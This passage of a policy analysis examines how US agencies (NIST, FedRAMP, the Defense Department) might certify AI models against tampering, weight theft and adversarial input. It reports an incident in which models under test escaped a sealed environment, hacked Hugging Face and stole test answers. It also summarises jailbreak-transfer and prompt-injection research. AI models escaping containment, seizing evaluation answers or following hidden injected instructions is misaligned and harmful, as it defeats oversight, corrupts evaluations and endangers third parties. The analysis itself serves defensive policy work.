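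A NIST question-and-answer page gave early fiscal 2026, the last months of 2025, as the goal for a first public draft. In its January outline, NIST moved the first two drafts to the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended on June 30. Neither draft is on the project page. NIST expected to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources". The overlay that would apply to ChatGPT or Gemini therefore has no published controls yet, and the overlay for developers is due after that one.

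NIST is also revising the taxonomy of attacks behind the overlays. It builds each overlay by matching the attacks in the 2025 edition to SP 800-53 controls, identifying which controls the moderate baseline already includes, and tailoring the selected controls to the use case. On November 9, NIST released a draft of a new edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), with comments open until December 18 (NIST, 2026). The draft focuses on attacks against AI agents, so it will probably improve the agent overlays most.

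### How an overlay could become binding

NIST says that the overlays are optional and that organizations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. An overlay would bind a provider only if someone with authority over that provider adopted it, and neither FedRAMP nor the Defense Department is required to do so.

FedRAMP could add an overlay's controls to its Rev5 baselines, but it stops taking new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027, and NIST may not have finished its overlay series by then. Existing Rev5 services could still use the new controls. New applicants will take the 20x route, for which FedRAMP would have to turn the overlay into Key Security Indicators. One indicator might require a provider to show that the weights it is running match an approved hash. FedRAMP could start from the existing links between its indicators and SP 800-53 controls.

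An overlay also may not suit every product, because NIST assumes that an organization has already put the moderate baseline in place. That assumption fits Class C, but a Class B service starts with fewer controls and might have no SI-7 process to extend to the weights. NIST has said it will revisit the assumption.

In the Defense Department, DISA could add the controls to its requirements for cloud services, or the department could use them in its section 1513 framework. Congress told the department to build on the SP 800 series, and the overlays will be interagency reports outside that series. But the controls they adjust come from the series, and the department has enough discretion to use the overlays.

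Without waiting for either program, a civilian agency can adopt an overlay for its own systems, as the Department of Education did with supply chain controls. With a closed commercial model, it would also need the vendor's agreement, so the contract matters. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported on October 1 that the General Services Administration (GSA) had issued AI purchasing terms that buyers could use immediately, ahead of formal rulemaking. GSA could use the same method to require vendors to follow a finished overlay, and it buys so much that few vendors would want to lose its business.

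### What other guidance asks about weights and provenance

#### NIST's guide for developers

SP 800-218A already covers much of what the developer overlay would cover. NIST published it in July 2024 as a supplement to its general guide on secure software development, and the overlay project still draws on that edition. The supplement advises developers to protect weights and configuration settings from unauthorized access and change, to supply hashes or signatures for a model, and to keep records of the model's provenance, including the software that trained it. It also recommends checking training data for signs of poisoning.

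The practices in SP 800-218A address the period before delivery, which FedRAMP's scope rule doesn't clearly cover. But SP 800-218A is advice to the developer and doesn't require an inspection, so a company can follow all or half of it without an agency knowing which. Mapping the practices to the controls in SP 800-53 would help, because assessors already have procedures for testing those controls.

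#### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is broader and less specific. It applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework is a voluntary list of outcomes that an organization should aim for. The profile applies these outcomes to securing AI systems, using AI to defend networks, and resisting attackers who use AI, and only the first of these is about protecting the model.

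One outcome in the framework is that an organization assesses the authenticity and integrity of hardware and software before acquiring and using it. An agency could apply this to a model by asking its vendor where the weights came from and how anyone would know if they had changed. The outcome doesn't specify what evidence would be enough. Megas and colleagues leave that kind of detail to the overlays, which they describe as "implementation-focused".

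Megas and colleagues released the preliminary draft, IR 8596, on December 16, 2025, and took comments until January 30, 2026. NIST planned to follow it with an initial public draft during 2026. The preliminary draft appears to be the latest version, so an agency that cites the Profile in a contract is citing a draft that NIST plans to revise.

#### Supply chain guidance from the NSA and its allies

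The most practical advice is the guidance on AI supply chain risks that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published on October 16, 2025, with seven partner agencies, including the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its counterparts in Britain, Canada and Japan. The NSA released it in March 2026, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026). The full text is also available from New Zealand's NCSC as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*.

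The agencies organize the advice around questions a buyer can ask a vendor, such as "How do you ensure your model has not been maliciously modified?" They recommend hashes and signatures, but warn that these only check a file against its source and so miss any change made before publication, as in the earlier example of the altered weights. For data, the agencies look to fuller records of who has held a dataset and how it has changed since its creation, though they note that developers are still working on such methods. They refer readers to the same advice for models.

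They also recommend keeping a registry of verified, tested and approved model versions. For a government chatbot, the registry could record the hash of each approved version, and the provider could refuse to load anything else. An agency would then know which model it was using. Every new version would need testing first, which might slow down a provider that replaces its model several times a year.

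Some of the other suggestions suit only certain buyers. Training several models and comparing their answers may expose a poisoned one, but an agency can't retrain a commercial frontier model. Pruning or fine-tuning can disrupt malware hidden in a model's weights, but it often reduces performance somewhat and requires access to the weights file. With a closed model, an agency depends more on the suggested contract terms, especially the right to audit the vendor, and an audit could include comparing hashes.

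The agencies pay little attention to the theft of model weights. Their four headings for risks to models are malicious code in saved files, poisoning, hidden malware, and inputs that evade a model's defenses. They discuss how attackers might extract training data, and they tell organizations to consider who has access to their systems. But a buyer who asked only the listed questions might not learn how the developer protects its checkpoints.

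#### An AI bill of materials

The allied agencies tell organizations to require an AI bill of materials, which lists what went into a system, or an equivalent document. A useful bill of materials for an AI search product would name the model and its version, the sources of its training data, its known limitations, and the software that runs it.

On May 13, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its G7 partners published minimum elements for an AI software bill of materials, grouped into seven clusters, according to SamSearch's *CISA and G7 Issue New Guidance on AI Software Bill of Materials* (2026). The elements are voluntary.

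A bill of materials would be most useful after someone discovers a problem. If researchers found a planted behavior in a widely used model, agencies could search their lists to see which products used that model. A bill of materials is less useful as evidence that a model is sound. The list for the altered model in the earlier example could be entirely accurate, because the intruder changed the weights but not the components it lists. The list would help only if it included a hash of the weights from before the intrusion.

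### Testing frontier models before release

These documents all concern how organizations build and protect AI systems. Two other government efforts, both separate from cloud certification, examine models directly.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It required agencies to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyberattack and defense capabilities. If a model passes a threshold, the director of the NSA may designate it a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

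This testing measures how capable a model is, not how secure it is. A model's skill at finding software flaws doesn't show whether the model is well guarded or contains a planted trigger phrase. The order makes access subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Those protections should reduce the chance of a leak during the government's own tests, but they don't set any standard for how the developer stores the model.

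It is hard to establish how the process works in practice. The White House finalized the framework in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*) but had not published the text by September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for records and reached an agreement with the government that month. The administration still declined to produce key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

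The other effort comes from a testing center at NIST, originally called the AI Safety Institute, then CAISI, and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Major developers have signed voluntary agreements that let the center evaluate their models before release, with a focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The firm adds that testing under the June order may build on the center's work.

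Much of that work also concerns what a model might help someone do. In October 2026 the center's partner Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that models usually answered even when they recognized a question as potentially dangerous. The government can learn something about a model's safeguards from these results, but not whether a hidden instruction in an email would lead the model to leak a case file.

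The center also tested for that kind of weakness in its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading US models. Results like this would help an agency choose an assistant that reads email. This kind of test covers adversarial robustness but not tampering or theft, and how far it can be trusted is a separate question.

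#### Whether the results reach FedRAMP

No public source shows that these test results count toward cloud certification. The June order doesn't mention FedRAMP. It calls for sharing assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but doesn't list the officials who certify cloud services among the recipients. FedRAMP's rules on scope and supply chains don't require a result from either testing program, nor do its criteria for fast-tracking AI services. The unpublished framework could link the tests to certification, but an agency should not assume that a certified product has passed them.

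Linking FedRAMP to government model testing would be fairly easy in practice. FedRAMP could ask a provider to report whether the government had tested its model and, if so, which version. If the testers recorded a hash of the model's weights, an assessor could confirm that the government cloud was running the same weights. The filters and instructions around the model might still differ from those tested, and classified results would need separate handling.

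If FedRAMP relied on the NIST center's test results, political pressure on the center could affect certifications. Officials at the center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story that describes concerns about the center's independence.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a similar objection to the NSA's role, arguing that the agency's director should not both set the standard and judge which models meet it. It proposes bringing in outside assessors from federally funded research centers, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, which don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared federal officials would keep the final decision. The paper cites FedRAMP as the precedent for this arrangement but would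 not send the results to FedRAMP. Adding an assessor would take time and money, which the Federation considers manageable because the centers already have defense contracts, secure facilities and technical staff.

None of the proposals in the table below currently binds an AI developer or a cloud provider, though the June order binds the agencies that had to set up the testing.

| Proposal and current version | Model integrity | Weight theft | Adversarial robustness | Binding? |
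|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST overlays (COSIS): concept paper and one outline | Integrity checks, provenance and authenticity, proposed for predictive AI | Access limits and encryption proposed; no text yet for developers | Penetration testing, input checks and monitoring proposed | No |
| SP 800-218A: final, July 2024 | Hashes or signatures, provenance records, checks on training data | Protection of weights at the developer | Testing by the developer | No |
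| Cyber AI Profile: preliminary draft, December 2025 | General outcomes | General outcomes | General outcomes | No |
| Allied supply chain guidance: October 2025, released by the NSA in March 2026 | Hashes, provenance, a registry of approved versions | Little beyond general advice on access | Training against hostile inputs, monitoring | No |
| CISA and G7 bill of materials: May 2026 | Lists components, but does not show that the weights are unaltered | Not addressed | Not addressed | No |
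| Testing under the June 2026 order: framework final but unpublished | Not a stated aim | Protects the access given to the government | Measures hacking ability instead | On agencies only; voluntary for developers |
| NIST's testing center: voluntary agreements | Not a stated aim | Not a stated aim | Some tests of malicious instructions | No |

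## The view that more certification would add delay without adding security

Skeptics would leave these proposals voluntary. They argue that federal certification is already a weak guide to a cloud's security, so extending it to the model would give agencies another document but little extra protection. They also argue that certification is slow and expensive, and that delay can make agencies less safe. The administration shares some of these concerns. It suspended CMMC's second phase over its cost and ruled out mandatory licensing in its June 2026 order on frontier models.

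### Microsoft's GCC High

The best evidence for the first argument is FedRAMP's review of GCC High, a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government work. Dudley and Burke (2026) reconstructed the review from internal documents and interviews, some of them anonymous, in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, an investigation for the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica.

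The Justice Department approved GCC High for its own use in early 2020, and the package reached FedRAMP that April. FedRAMP's reviewers asked for data flow diagrams, which trace how data moves between servers and show where the system encrypts and decrypts it. Without the diagrams, they could not tell whether an intruder could read the data at some point along the way.

Microsoft said drawing diagrams for every service was too hard, so the reviewers asked it to start with one, the email service Exchange Online. Months later the company sent a white paper on its encryption strategy that left out where encryption began and ended. Former reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this detail. One of them said the two assessment firms Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told FedRAMP that they couldn't get complete information either. Kratos denies that it would approve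 a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams.

In October 2023 Brian Conrad, then FedRAMP's interim director, ended the review of Microsoft's GCC High. Staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft. The Justice Department, which already relied on GCC High, sided with Microsoft at a meeting that December.

Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review with a new team. The team put aside the dispute over diagrams and looked at other evidence, but finished reviewing only Exchange Online and Teams. The team found fundamental problems in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture."

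FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024, with conditions for continued government oversight. The team explained in its summary that a refusal would affect the agencies already using GCC High. In a cover report, FedRAMP listed the deficiencies, warned of unknown risks, and urged agencies to study the package and direct questions to Microsoft.

Microsoft disputes this account. In *Built on Trust*, Lorimer (2026), a Microsoft vice president, calls the reporting "flawed" and the review comprehensive, and says a plan for resolving leftover items is standard practice. John Bergin, Microsoft's liaison with FedRAMP, told ProPublica that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, so whatever the company drew was always missing something. Microsoft also says it never received the team's findings and has met the conditions.

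GSA answered that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide. By that standard, a frank cover report is a reasonable outcome. But Dudley and Burke note that agencies often lack the staff to do a thorough review themselves. Justice officials learned from ProPublica, not from FedRAMP, that Microsoft used engineers in China to service its government cloud systems. Microsoft says it told Justice officials about these engineers before 2020, though its written security plan did not mention them. It says it has since ended the practice.

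### What a review of a model would settle

If reviewers could not find out in four years how an email service encrypts its data, they might learn even less about a model. An engineer can look up or measure how a service encrypts data, but nobody can diagram where a planted behavior sits in a model's weights. A team could spend 480 hours prompting a model and be able to report only that it had found nothing wrong, which a busy agency might take to mean that the model is safe.

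The comparison with GCC High is less convincing for questions about where a model's weights file came from and who has access to it. GCC High was hard to map because Microsoft had built it on decades-old code. A reviewer could check a weights file by comparing two hashes, and could ask for a list of who can copy it. The case is therefore a better argument against certifying how a model behaves than against these checks.

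FedRAMP's reviewers noticed that essential information was missing but failed to make Microsoft supply it. By the end, so many agencies depended on the product that a refusal no longer seemed realistic. ProPublica has since written that Microsoft effectively wore the team down, and presented the case as a warning for the government's adoption of AI.

AI services could acquire the same advantage. Agencies already widely use those with pilot certifications, and in July 2026 FedRAMP removed the 12-month limit on those certifications (FedRAMP, 2026). Providers must show progress toward the full rules or lose their listing, but removing a chatbot that much of the government uses every day might be as hard as refusing GCC High.

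### How long certification takes and what it costs

There are official figures for the older Rev5 route but hardly any for 20x. The times below come mainly from a year-end review by FedRAMP (2025), and the costs from *Cloud Security*, an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress.

| | Rev5 | 20x |
|---|---|---|
| Whole process | Two to three years for a new service, once it found a sponsor (late 2024) | No official average; the first full Class C certification came about two months after applications opened |
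| FedRAMP's final review | Over a year, at times nearly two (late 2024); under 30 days by September 2025 | Goal of 30 days |
| Cost to the provider | $300,000 to $3.7 million (2020 to 2022) | No official figure |
| Cost to the sponsoring agency | $12,000 to $706,000 per service (2020 to 2022) | No sponsor needed |

The cost figures are rough because only eight providers gave GAO an estimate, and they counted different things. One company's $367,000 covered only its assessor, while a small business reported $3 million, including staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure.

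The two-month figure for 20x comes from a single case and excludes any work the company did before applying. In the earlier pilot, the first approvals came about three and a half months after the pilot opened.

Rev5's final review became faster partly because its purpose changed. FedRAMP says that its board let reviewers concentrate on whether agencies had the information they needed, instead of trying to eliminate all risk. The program then approved 131 Rev5 services in fiscal 2025, although it had planned for 50. Some of the increase came from greater efficiency and some from the narrower review, which a requirement to examine models would broaden again.

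There is no official answer on whether 20x is cheaper. The law requires FedRAMP to review what independent assessments cost, but FedRAMP's *RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* says the program has "no insight" into the figures because providers pay assessors directly. This January 2026 proposal would have required providers to report them. Commenters objected that the prices were private business information, and some warned that companies might falsify them. FedRAMP dropped the plan in February, according to its *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (2026).

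For AI, delays in updating a certified service may matter more than the initial wait for certification. In December 2023 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, complained that FedRAMP often took 4 to 12 months to handle a request for a significant change to an approved service. At that pace, a developer that releases several models a year would have replaced a model before agencies could use it. Most changes no longer have to wait for approval, but the old delays could return if every new version of a model needed its own review. Those delays could also weaken security, because an agency waiting for approval would have to keep using the old model even when the new one resists hostile input better.

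### Unapproved tools and large vendors

Skeptics also warn that staff who can't get an approved tool will use an unapproved one. This is easy to believe of chatbots, since an employee can open a public one in a browser. Unapproved cloud services are common. GAO found that nine agencies, including GSA itself, reported using them in early fiscal 2023.

But GAO's evidence doesn't show that delay was the cause. Officials at two departments said that some services met a specific need and that others were in use before FedRAMP existed. GAO also blamed the White House budget office for not monitoring whether agencies followed the rules. More recently, GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026) reported that 15 of 24 agencies had trouble getting FedRAMP-authorized services. GAO finished that audit in June, before any service had a full 20x certification, so it can't show whether 20x has helped.

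The evidence that certification favors large vendors is stronger. FedRAMP acknowledges that Rev5 typically requires a provider to set up entire public-sector teams and build a separate "gov cloud", and that these government versions were often worse and more expensive than the commercial ones. Small businesses told GAO that agencies wanted their products but would not take on the cost of sponsoring them. GCC High shows another advantage of size, because a start-up with no federal customers could not have argued that denying it authorization would disrupt several agencies.

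The 20x route needs no sponsor, but a badly designed model requirement could restore larger firms' advantage. If every provider had to prove that its model had not been tampered with, a start-up that rents its model from a larger competitor might have to ask that competitor for the records.

### Waterman on measured outcomes and fast repair

Waterman wants FedRAMP to judge providers more on how they handle security flaws and less on what they write about them. In a speech on July 23, 2026, he said that a company should not sell to the government if it can't deal with a known, exploitable flaw on the open internet within days. He described compliance as "how you assure us that you're doing that", according to Nextgov's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026). He announced no new enforcement.

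Waterman's example was an incident OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier. The company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had loosened their usual safeguards and was running them in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. The models found a previously unknown flaw, escaped, and moved through OpenAI's research systems until they reached the internet. They then used stolen credentials and more unknown flaws to enter Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and took the answers to the test. Hugging Face said the attack involved thousands of actions over a weekend. Nextgov's *Compliance theater is over* (2026), a commentary on the speech, argues that periodic reviews will not catch attacks that move this fast.

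FedRAMP's new rules on vulnerabilities follow the same thinking. FedRAMP calls the monthly scans that most Rev5 services still run "insufficient". Providers must start reducing the risk from the most serious exposed flaws within two or four days, depending on the potential harm, and 20x providers must check the state of their systems at least every three days. The vulnerability rules become mandatory for all certified services on December 7, 2026, with a grace period until March 7, 2027.

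Under another FedRAMP rule, the program measures an outcome by sending a test message to each provider's security contact every quarter and counting who responds. In July, 652 services responded and 10 did not, despite repeated emails, and FedRAMP began the process of revoking those 10. An assessor who read only the providers' written procedures might have passed them all.

Waterman was discussing software flaws, not model certification, and his approach suits some model-level problems better than others. If researchers find that an assistant obeys instructions hidden in email, the provider probably can't retrain the model in four days, but it can cut off the assistant's access to outside mail. FedRAMP's rules allow this kind of temporary fix. If someone steals the model's weights, however, a repair doesn't help, because the thief keeps them. A provider also can't repair a planted behavior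 that nobody has found. The three-day checks could catch a later change to the weights if they included a hash comparison.

Someone also has to decide which outcomes to measure. In its review of the second 20x pilot, FedRAMP (2026) praises the new approach for freeing security teams from "checkbox compliance and performative security", but also reports that assessors were unsure how deeply to test. They would have even less guidance for testing an AI model, because no indicator mentions one.

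#### What a Class measures

Skeptics can also cite FedRAMP's description of its Classes. FedRAMP says a Class indicates how much information a provider has committed to supplying, not "the level of security or protection provided". It also says many companies with excellent security choose Class A or B because the reporting required for higher Classes would push their government prices above their commercial ones.

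A model requirement in Class C or D would therefore mainly increase what the provider reports. It would not by itself make the model safer, and a developer with a well-guarded model could avoid it by choosing a lower Class. Reformers can agree with this and still want the requirement, because agencies currently have little information about the model.

### The reformers' reply

Reformers see GCC High as a reason to demand better evidence. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who co-wrote the 2024 White House memorandum on FedRAMP, is among the sharpest critics of its approval, but he does not conclude that the government should review less. He argues that the public expects FedRAMP to protect it when agencies hand data to cloud companies, and won't accept that the program only processes paperwork.

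Microsoft could answer a request for diagrams with a white paper describing its strategy in general terms, but a white paper cannot substitute for a hash. Reformers also want agencies to ask before they sign a contract, while they can still walk away. By 2023, the Justice Department could no longer easily do that.

The Hugging Face incident also supports the reformers more than Waterman's use of it suggests. The models escaped through OpenAI's research systems, which are of a kind that a FedRAMP assessment may not cover. A provider could meet every repair deadline for its certified service and still have weaknesses in the systems where it trains and tests its models.

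Reformers answer the objection about cost by saying they want duties only for the few companies that train frontier models. About 660 services were certified in July 2026, and most of their providers train no such model. If a developer proved once that it guarded its weights, every service built on the model could reuse the result, so a start-up would only need to show which model it runs. Reviewers could inspect a developer's storage once a year without holding up each new release. Tests of the model's behavior would have to be repeated for new versions, so the complaint about delay applies mainly to those tests.

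Limiting the rule to frontier developers would answer most of the argument about burden, but it would make the problem of leverage worse. A handful of developers with products in use across the government would be at least as hard to refuse as Microsoft was. The government would also need people able to judge the developers' evidence. FedRAMP began fiscal 2026 with nearly ten full-time positions unfilled and called hiring its biggest risk. The rule would also need a definition of "frontier" that excludes a small firm adapting a published model.

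### What evidence could settle

Much of this dispute is factual, and FedRAMP could collect some of the facts by timing a few trial assessments of models and publishing the hours and cost, even without industry-wide price data. The argument about delay would lose most of its force if an assessor could finish the work in three days, but reformers would have to drop that part of their plan if each version took six months.

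Agencies could also count how many employees use unapproved chatbots before and after an approved one arrives. If the number barely changed, slow certification would be a poor explanation for unapproved use. To test whether certification predicts security, agencies could compare the breach records and repair times of certified services with those of similar uncertified ones. In 2023 Chinese state hackers broke into GCC, a Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had authorized, but a single case can't show how often they would have succeeded without the review.

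Evidence could also show whether a review of a model would find anything, and the answer may differ between a tampered file and a planted behavior. Congress and the White House must decide how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk, and whether FedRAMP should be able to refuse a service that agencies already depend on, because evidence can't settle either question.

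## Whether theft of weights from the developer would count, and why it matters to agencies

The four views disagree about a theft of model weights that happens outside the certified cloud. If existing controls already cover the model, the theft should count as a security failure of the service. Reformers say it does not count, which is one reason they want new duties for developers. An agency that assesses its own models needs at least to hear about the theft. A skeptic will ask whether the theft harms the agency.

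Suppose a company sells a model to the public and, through a FedRAMP-certified service, to a benefits agency. An intruder breaks into the company's research cluster and copies the weights of the model the agency uses. The government copy is unaltered, so its hash still matches and the agency's staff notice no change. The company discovers the theft three weeks later and has to decide whom to tell.

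### The theft under FedRAMP's rules

The company can probably say that the cluster is outside its assessment scope, because FedRAMP's scope rule does not clearly cover the systems where a developer trains and stores a model. If the cluster is outside the scope, no assessor had to examine it, and FedRAMP's controls may never have applied there.

The company may still have to report the theft. FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* requires providers to evaluate incidents promptly. Under the federal legal definition that FedRAMP uses, an incident includes any event that, without lawful authority, jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of an information system. The theft of secret weights fits that definition. FedRAMP's *RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures*, the proposal behind the current rules, explained that the program was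 dropping an earlier limit to events affecting federal customer data.

A provider has to report only a "FedRAMP reportable incident", meaning one that affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data.

On the most natural reading, the theft is not reportable. Federal customer data is what the agency supplies, such as case files and prompts, and the research cluster held none of it. The company made the weights itself, before the agency used them. The theft could lead to a breach of the agency's data only if someone used the weights to design an attack, delivered it to the agency's copy of the model, and succeeded. Each of these steps is uncertain, so the theft does not obviously make a breach "likely".

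The older procedures would have suited this case better. They covered any suspected or confirmed incident that caused "actual or potential loss of confidentiality, integrity, or availability of the cloud service". Stealing the weights arguably breaches the confidentiality of the service's main component. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the change from "potential" to "likely" appears to narrow what providers must report. Some existing services may remain under the old wording until January, but FedRAMP calls that wording broad and often unclear, and says that most certified providers rarely reported any incident to the program under it.

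The best argument for reporting a theft of weights under the new rules is that the intruder may also have stolen a way into the government environment. Some engineers at an AI company work on both research systems and the live service. An intruder who took their passwords, or the keys that sign new versions of the model, could use them to attack the government environment. A company that cannot yet rule this out has good reason to treat harm to agency data as likely. Reporting also fits FedRAMP's stated aim of hearing about "meaningful incidents that an agency customer would not otherwise be aware of", because an agency would have no other way to learn of a theft from a private cluster.

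Someone could also argue that an exact copy of the model makes attacking the agency so much easier that a breach becomes likely. The strength of that argument depends on the evidence that stolen weights help an attacker.

A cautious company would report the theft. But a company that had traced the intruder's path and found no way into the government service could reasonably decide not to, and FedRAMP's procedure would then require nothing more. FedRAMP tells providers to assume the worst when they don't know how badly an incident affects customers, but this applies only to the severity rating, which a provider works out after deciding that the incident is reportable. The severity scale also has no obvious place for stolen weights, because it mostly measures interruptions to the service and damage to customers' data.

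The company could then truthfully tell the agency in its next quarterly report that no reportable incident had occurred. FedRAMP can step in when a provider seems to report too little and give it three months to fix its procedures. But a provider that applied the definition and reached a defensible answer has not broken the rule.

The agency might still learn of the theft, more slowly, through the rules on vulnerabilities. FedRAMP's definition of a vulnerability includes "exposures" and other potential weaknesses in protection, and a company might count stolen weights as an exposure. Because the company cannot get the weights back, it might have to list the theft among the vulnerabilities it has accepted, which also go into the quarterly report. This reading is untested, so an agency should not rely on it.

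The answer would be different if the company had fine-tuned a version of the model on the agency's case files and kept a copy on the research cluster. Models can memorize parts of their training data, so a thief might be able to extract passages from the files. The theft would then probably affect the confidentiality of federal customer data, and the company would have to report it.

### The theft under the Defense Department's rules

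A company that sells the same model to the military under a provisional authorization has two more sets of incident rules to consider.

DISA's guide for cloud providers defines a breach as unauthorized access to government data, or to "systems or facilities storing or processing government data". The research cluster does not store or process government data, so the theft is not a breach under this definition. DISA also tells cloud service providers (CSPs) to coordinate with the department on incidents "affecting the security posture of the CSP and the CSP's cloud service". A stricter reader could argue that this covers the theft, because a break-in at a company's research site affects the company's security posture in the ordinary sense. But the instruction mainly establishes whom the provider should contact, and it would not support the stricter reading if the developer and the cloud provider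 were different companies.

DISA requires a provider to send its first report within one hour of the provider's own security team deciding that an incident is reportable. If the team decides that it isn't, the one-hour deadline never applies.

DFARS's *Cloud Computing Services* (2023), a standard clause for the department's information technology contracts, goes further than the guide. It defines a cyber incident as any action taken over a computer network that compromises an information system or its contents, or that harms or could harm them. A compromise includes disclosing information to unauthorized people. Neither definition mentions government data, so the theft qualifies. The contractor must report all cyber incidents "related to the cloud computing service provided under this contract."

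The dispute would be over "related to". The company could say that its research cluster has no connection to the service the military bought. The department could answer that the thief now has a copy of the model that runs in that service. The department has the better argument, because "related to" is a loose phrase and the model is the main thing the military is paying for. A company that kept quiet would be taking a larger legal risk than it would under FedRAMP's rules. (A dishonest employee who carried the weights out on a disk might escape the clause, since the definition requires actions through computer networks.)

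The clause also requires the contractor to preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days after its report and to give the department, if it asks, access to what it needs for a forensic analysis. Investigators could then check whether the intruder had only read the weights or had also been able to change them.

Contractors must pass the clause on to subcontractors whose work involves, or may involve, cloud services. The clause would therefore bind a developer that runs its model on its own servers for a reseller, but it might not bind one that licenses the weights for the reseller to host, because a license is not a cloud service. The department kept the clause when it rewrote this part of its purchasing rules in *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 39* (2026). The contract rules that section 1513 calls for could eventually cover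 theft from a developer more directly.

| Rule | What the incident must involve | How certain the effect must be | Is this theft reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP's older procedures | The cloud service | Actual or potential | Arguably |
| FedRAMP's 2026 rules | Federal customer data | Actual or likely | Probably not |
| DISA's guide | Government data, or systems and facilities that hold it | Actual unauthorized access or loss of control | Probably not |
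| Defense contract clause | An information system or its contents, with a link to the cloud service | Actual or potential | Probably |

### What stolen weights add to an attack

Under FedRAMP's test, the company has to judge whether the theft makes a breach of agency data likely. That depends partly on how much the weights would help someone attack the agency's copy.

An attacker without the weights can only send prompts and read the answers. According to *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), an attacker with the weights can also calculate how a change in the prompt would affect the model's behavior, and can directly alter the weights or the model's calculations as it runs. A thief can do all this on private computers, without usage limits or monitoring.

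A thief who alters a stolen copy of the model does not affect the agency's copy. The thief may be able to remove the stolen copy's safeguards and use it to plan crimes, which would seriously harm the public but would not expose the agency's files. *Activation Surgery* (2026) tests an attack of this sort, which alters the model's internal calculations without changing the prompt. The attack's success rates are therefore weak evidence of the risk to an agency. Attacks that consist of text are a greater concern for the agency, because a thief can develop the text on the stolen copy and then send it to the agency's copy.

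Most of the research concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. A benefits agency has more to fear from instructions hidden in a document, like those in the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. In both cases the attacker looks for text that overrides the model's training, so the jailbreak studies are relevant, but their success rates don't measure how often hidden instructions would work.

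#### Attacks built on one copy and used on another

The experiment closest to the theft is in *One Leak Away* (2025). Tan, Wen and colleagues started with eight models whose weights were public and targeted five versions of each, fine-tuned for tasks such as mathematics and programming. They tried to jailbreak these versions with 100 harmful requests, varying how much access the attacker had. The public parent model represents the stolen weights, and the fine-tuned version represents a government model that the developer has since adjusted.

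The table gives the average success rate across the eight parent models, calculated from each model's results. The top three rows are versions of the same established attack.

| Weights the attacker has | Attack | Average success | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own | Established attack | 49.8% | 29.6% to 70.2% |
| The parent's only | Established attack | 21.9% | 9.4% to 39.6% |
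| Neither; only other models' | Established attack | 13.1% | 0.6% to 40.2% |
| The parent's only | New attack by Tan and colleagues | 75.9% | 62.6% to 89.0% |

With the established attack, having the target's own weights more than doubled the average success rate compared with having only the parent's. Having the parent's weights was better than having neither for six of the eight models. If the agency's service runs exactly the stolen weights, the thief has the access described in the first row.

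The new attack used only the parent's weights, yet it outperformed the established attack on all eight models, even though the established attack had full access to the target. The quality of an attack can therefore matter more than the attacker's level of access. The result also suggests that a developer could not protect an agency after a theft just by fine-tuning the stolen model a little further, because many of the parent's weaknesses survive fine-tuning. Replacing it with a newer model that was not built from the same weights would help more.

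There are two reasons to be cautious about applying these figures to a commercial chatbot. The models were small, with roughly 7 billion to 13 billion weights each. Also, the attackers who lacked the target's weights could not send it prompts or see its answers, whereas anyone can question the public version of a commercial model thousands of times. The experiment therefore does not make the useful comparison, which is between a thief who has the weights and an ordinary customer.

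#### Attacks without the weights

Attackers can already do a lot through the public interface. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt attacks and defenses, reports results for 16 attacks that don't require the weights. On models with no extra defenses, the same attacks succeeded 26.5% of the time against closed models and 36.8% against open ones.

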